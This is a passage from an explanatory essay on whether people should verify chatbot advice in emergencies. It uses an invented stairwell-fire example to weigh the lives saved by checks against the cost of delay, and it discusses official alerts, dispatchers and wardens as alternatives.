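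That delay matters a lot to someone with many decisions to make. At these average speeds, a person would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw the advice immediately and about 17 if they answered first. An emergency doctor with a queue of patients might reasonably prefer the faster method. For the visitor, who has one decision to make, the importance of the delay depends on how much more dangerous the building becomes in 14 seconds.

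Answering before seeing the advice helped some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, participants who often followed flawed advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The other participants were no more accurate on those puzzles when they answered first, and they took longer. A chatbot could ask only users who tend to defer to answer first, but it would have to identify them before the emergency.

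Evidence beyond the face-matching experiment also supports the other part of the objection, that checks lead people to reject good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams who could consult two AI systems missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. When one of the two systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to use correct advice 64.5% of the time. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a risky way to check the first, because people may listen to whichever one agrees with them.

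An example with invented numbers shows how these harms and benefits compare. Suppose 1,000 visitors ask a chatbot which stairwell to take, and it names a safe one for 900 and a blocked one for 100. As in the earlier example, a look at the door reveals smoke at half of the blocked stairwells and at one in 20 of the safe ones. Everyone who sees smoke turns back. One in ten people who enter a blocked stairwell dies, and so does one in 50 of those who turn back and find another way out. Nobody who takes a safe stairwell dies.

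The check turns 50 people away from blocked stairwells. Five of them would have died, and now one does, so it saves four lives. It also turns 45 people away from safe stairwells, which costs 0.9 lives on average. Finally, it delays all 1,000 people. If each second of delay kills one person in 10,000, then:

lives saved = 4 − 0.9 − (0.1 × seconds of delay)

The check saves lives if it takes less than 31 seconds. In a fire that spreads five times as fast, the limit is about six seconds. The table applies this to a two-second glance and to the delays in two of the experiments, assuming that every check reveals the same amount of smoke.

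| Check | Slower fire | Faster fire |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at the door (2 seconds) | 2.9 lives saved | 2.1 lives saved |
| Answer before seeing advice (14 seconds) | 1.7 lives saved | 3.9 lives lost |
| Wait for the advice (30 seconds) | 0.1 lives saved | 11.9 lives lost |

Delay is harmful because it affects everyone, while only the 50 people who avoid a blocked stairwell benefit. The objection to delay therefore holds for a compulsory pause in a fast fire, but is much weaker for a glance.

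The chatbot's accuracy changes the result even more. If it is right 60% of the time, the same check is worthwhile in the slower fire if it delays people by up to 154 seconds. If it is right 99% of the time, the check causes more deaths than it prevents even when it takes no time, because it saves 0.4 lives but turns about 50 people away from safe stairwells, which causes one death. With a chatbot that accurate, people who see a little smoke would be safer continuing, since the route is still safe for about nine in ten of them. A chatbot without a floor plan or a report of the fire is unlikely to be nearly that accurate about stairwells.

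Some checks need not add delay. The visitor can look at both ends of the corridor while a reasoning model works out its answer. Buçinca and colleagues similarly expected their 30-second wait to give people time to form their own view. A chatbot could show a short line such as "Check the doors for smoke" while it prepares its answer. But the visitor would have to look up from the screen, and if she finds a clear exit before the answer is ready, she should leave.

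### Outside the chatbot

An official alert that reaches people directly avoids much of this trade-off, because nobody has to ask for it or wait for a reply. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025), an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, proposes that social media platforms place official alerts above search results and posts during an emergency. The crisis mechanism in Europe's Digital Services Act can already require large platforms to promote official information.

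The same arrangement could work in a chatbot. A copy of the official tsunami warning for Hawaii, like the alert Google added to its search results, would have contradicted Grok's false report that the warning had been cancelled. Reading the alert would take a few seconds at most, but people would have to notice that it conflicted with the chatbot's answer on the same screen.

Beaty also wants authorities to announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its start, with signed messages and consistent branding. If people knew what a real all-clear looked like, a chatbot's false one might be less convincing. He proposes showing people typical fakes before the hurricane or wildfire season, and considers the rumour-control pages of FEMA, the American emergency management agency, a good start. Such pages help only people who visit them, which someone in a hurry is unlikely to do.

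The article reports no test of these proposals on people in an emergency. The best evidence for official alerts is indirect. In the Chinese experiments, people trusted government warnings more than AI ones. That trust is also a risk if a chatbot drafted the alert and nobody checked it.

The visitor can't learn from regional alerts which stairwell to use, so she needs someone with information about the building. The virtual metro station study suggests that most people would follow a uniformed warden pointing to an exit. If there is no warden, she can call the emergency number. The dispatcher can't see the corridor either, but may have heard from other callers where the smoke is. Dispatchers also relay callers' information to crews on their way, as Hou and colleagues describe, so the call can bring help even if the advice is no better than the chatbot's. She can also watch the doors and keep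 walking while she talks.
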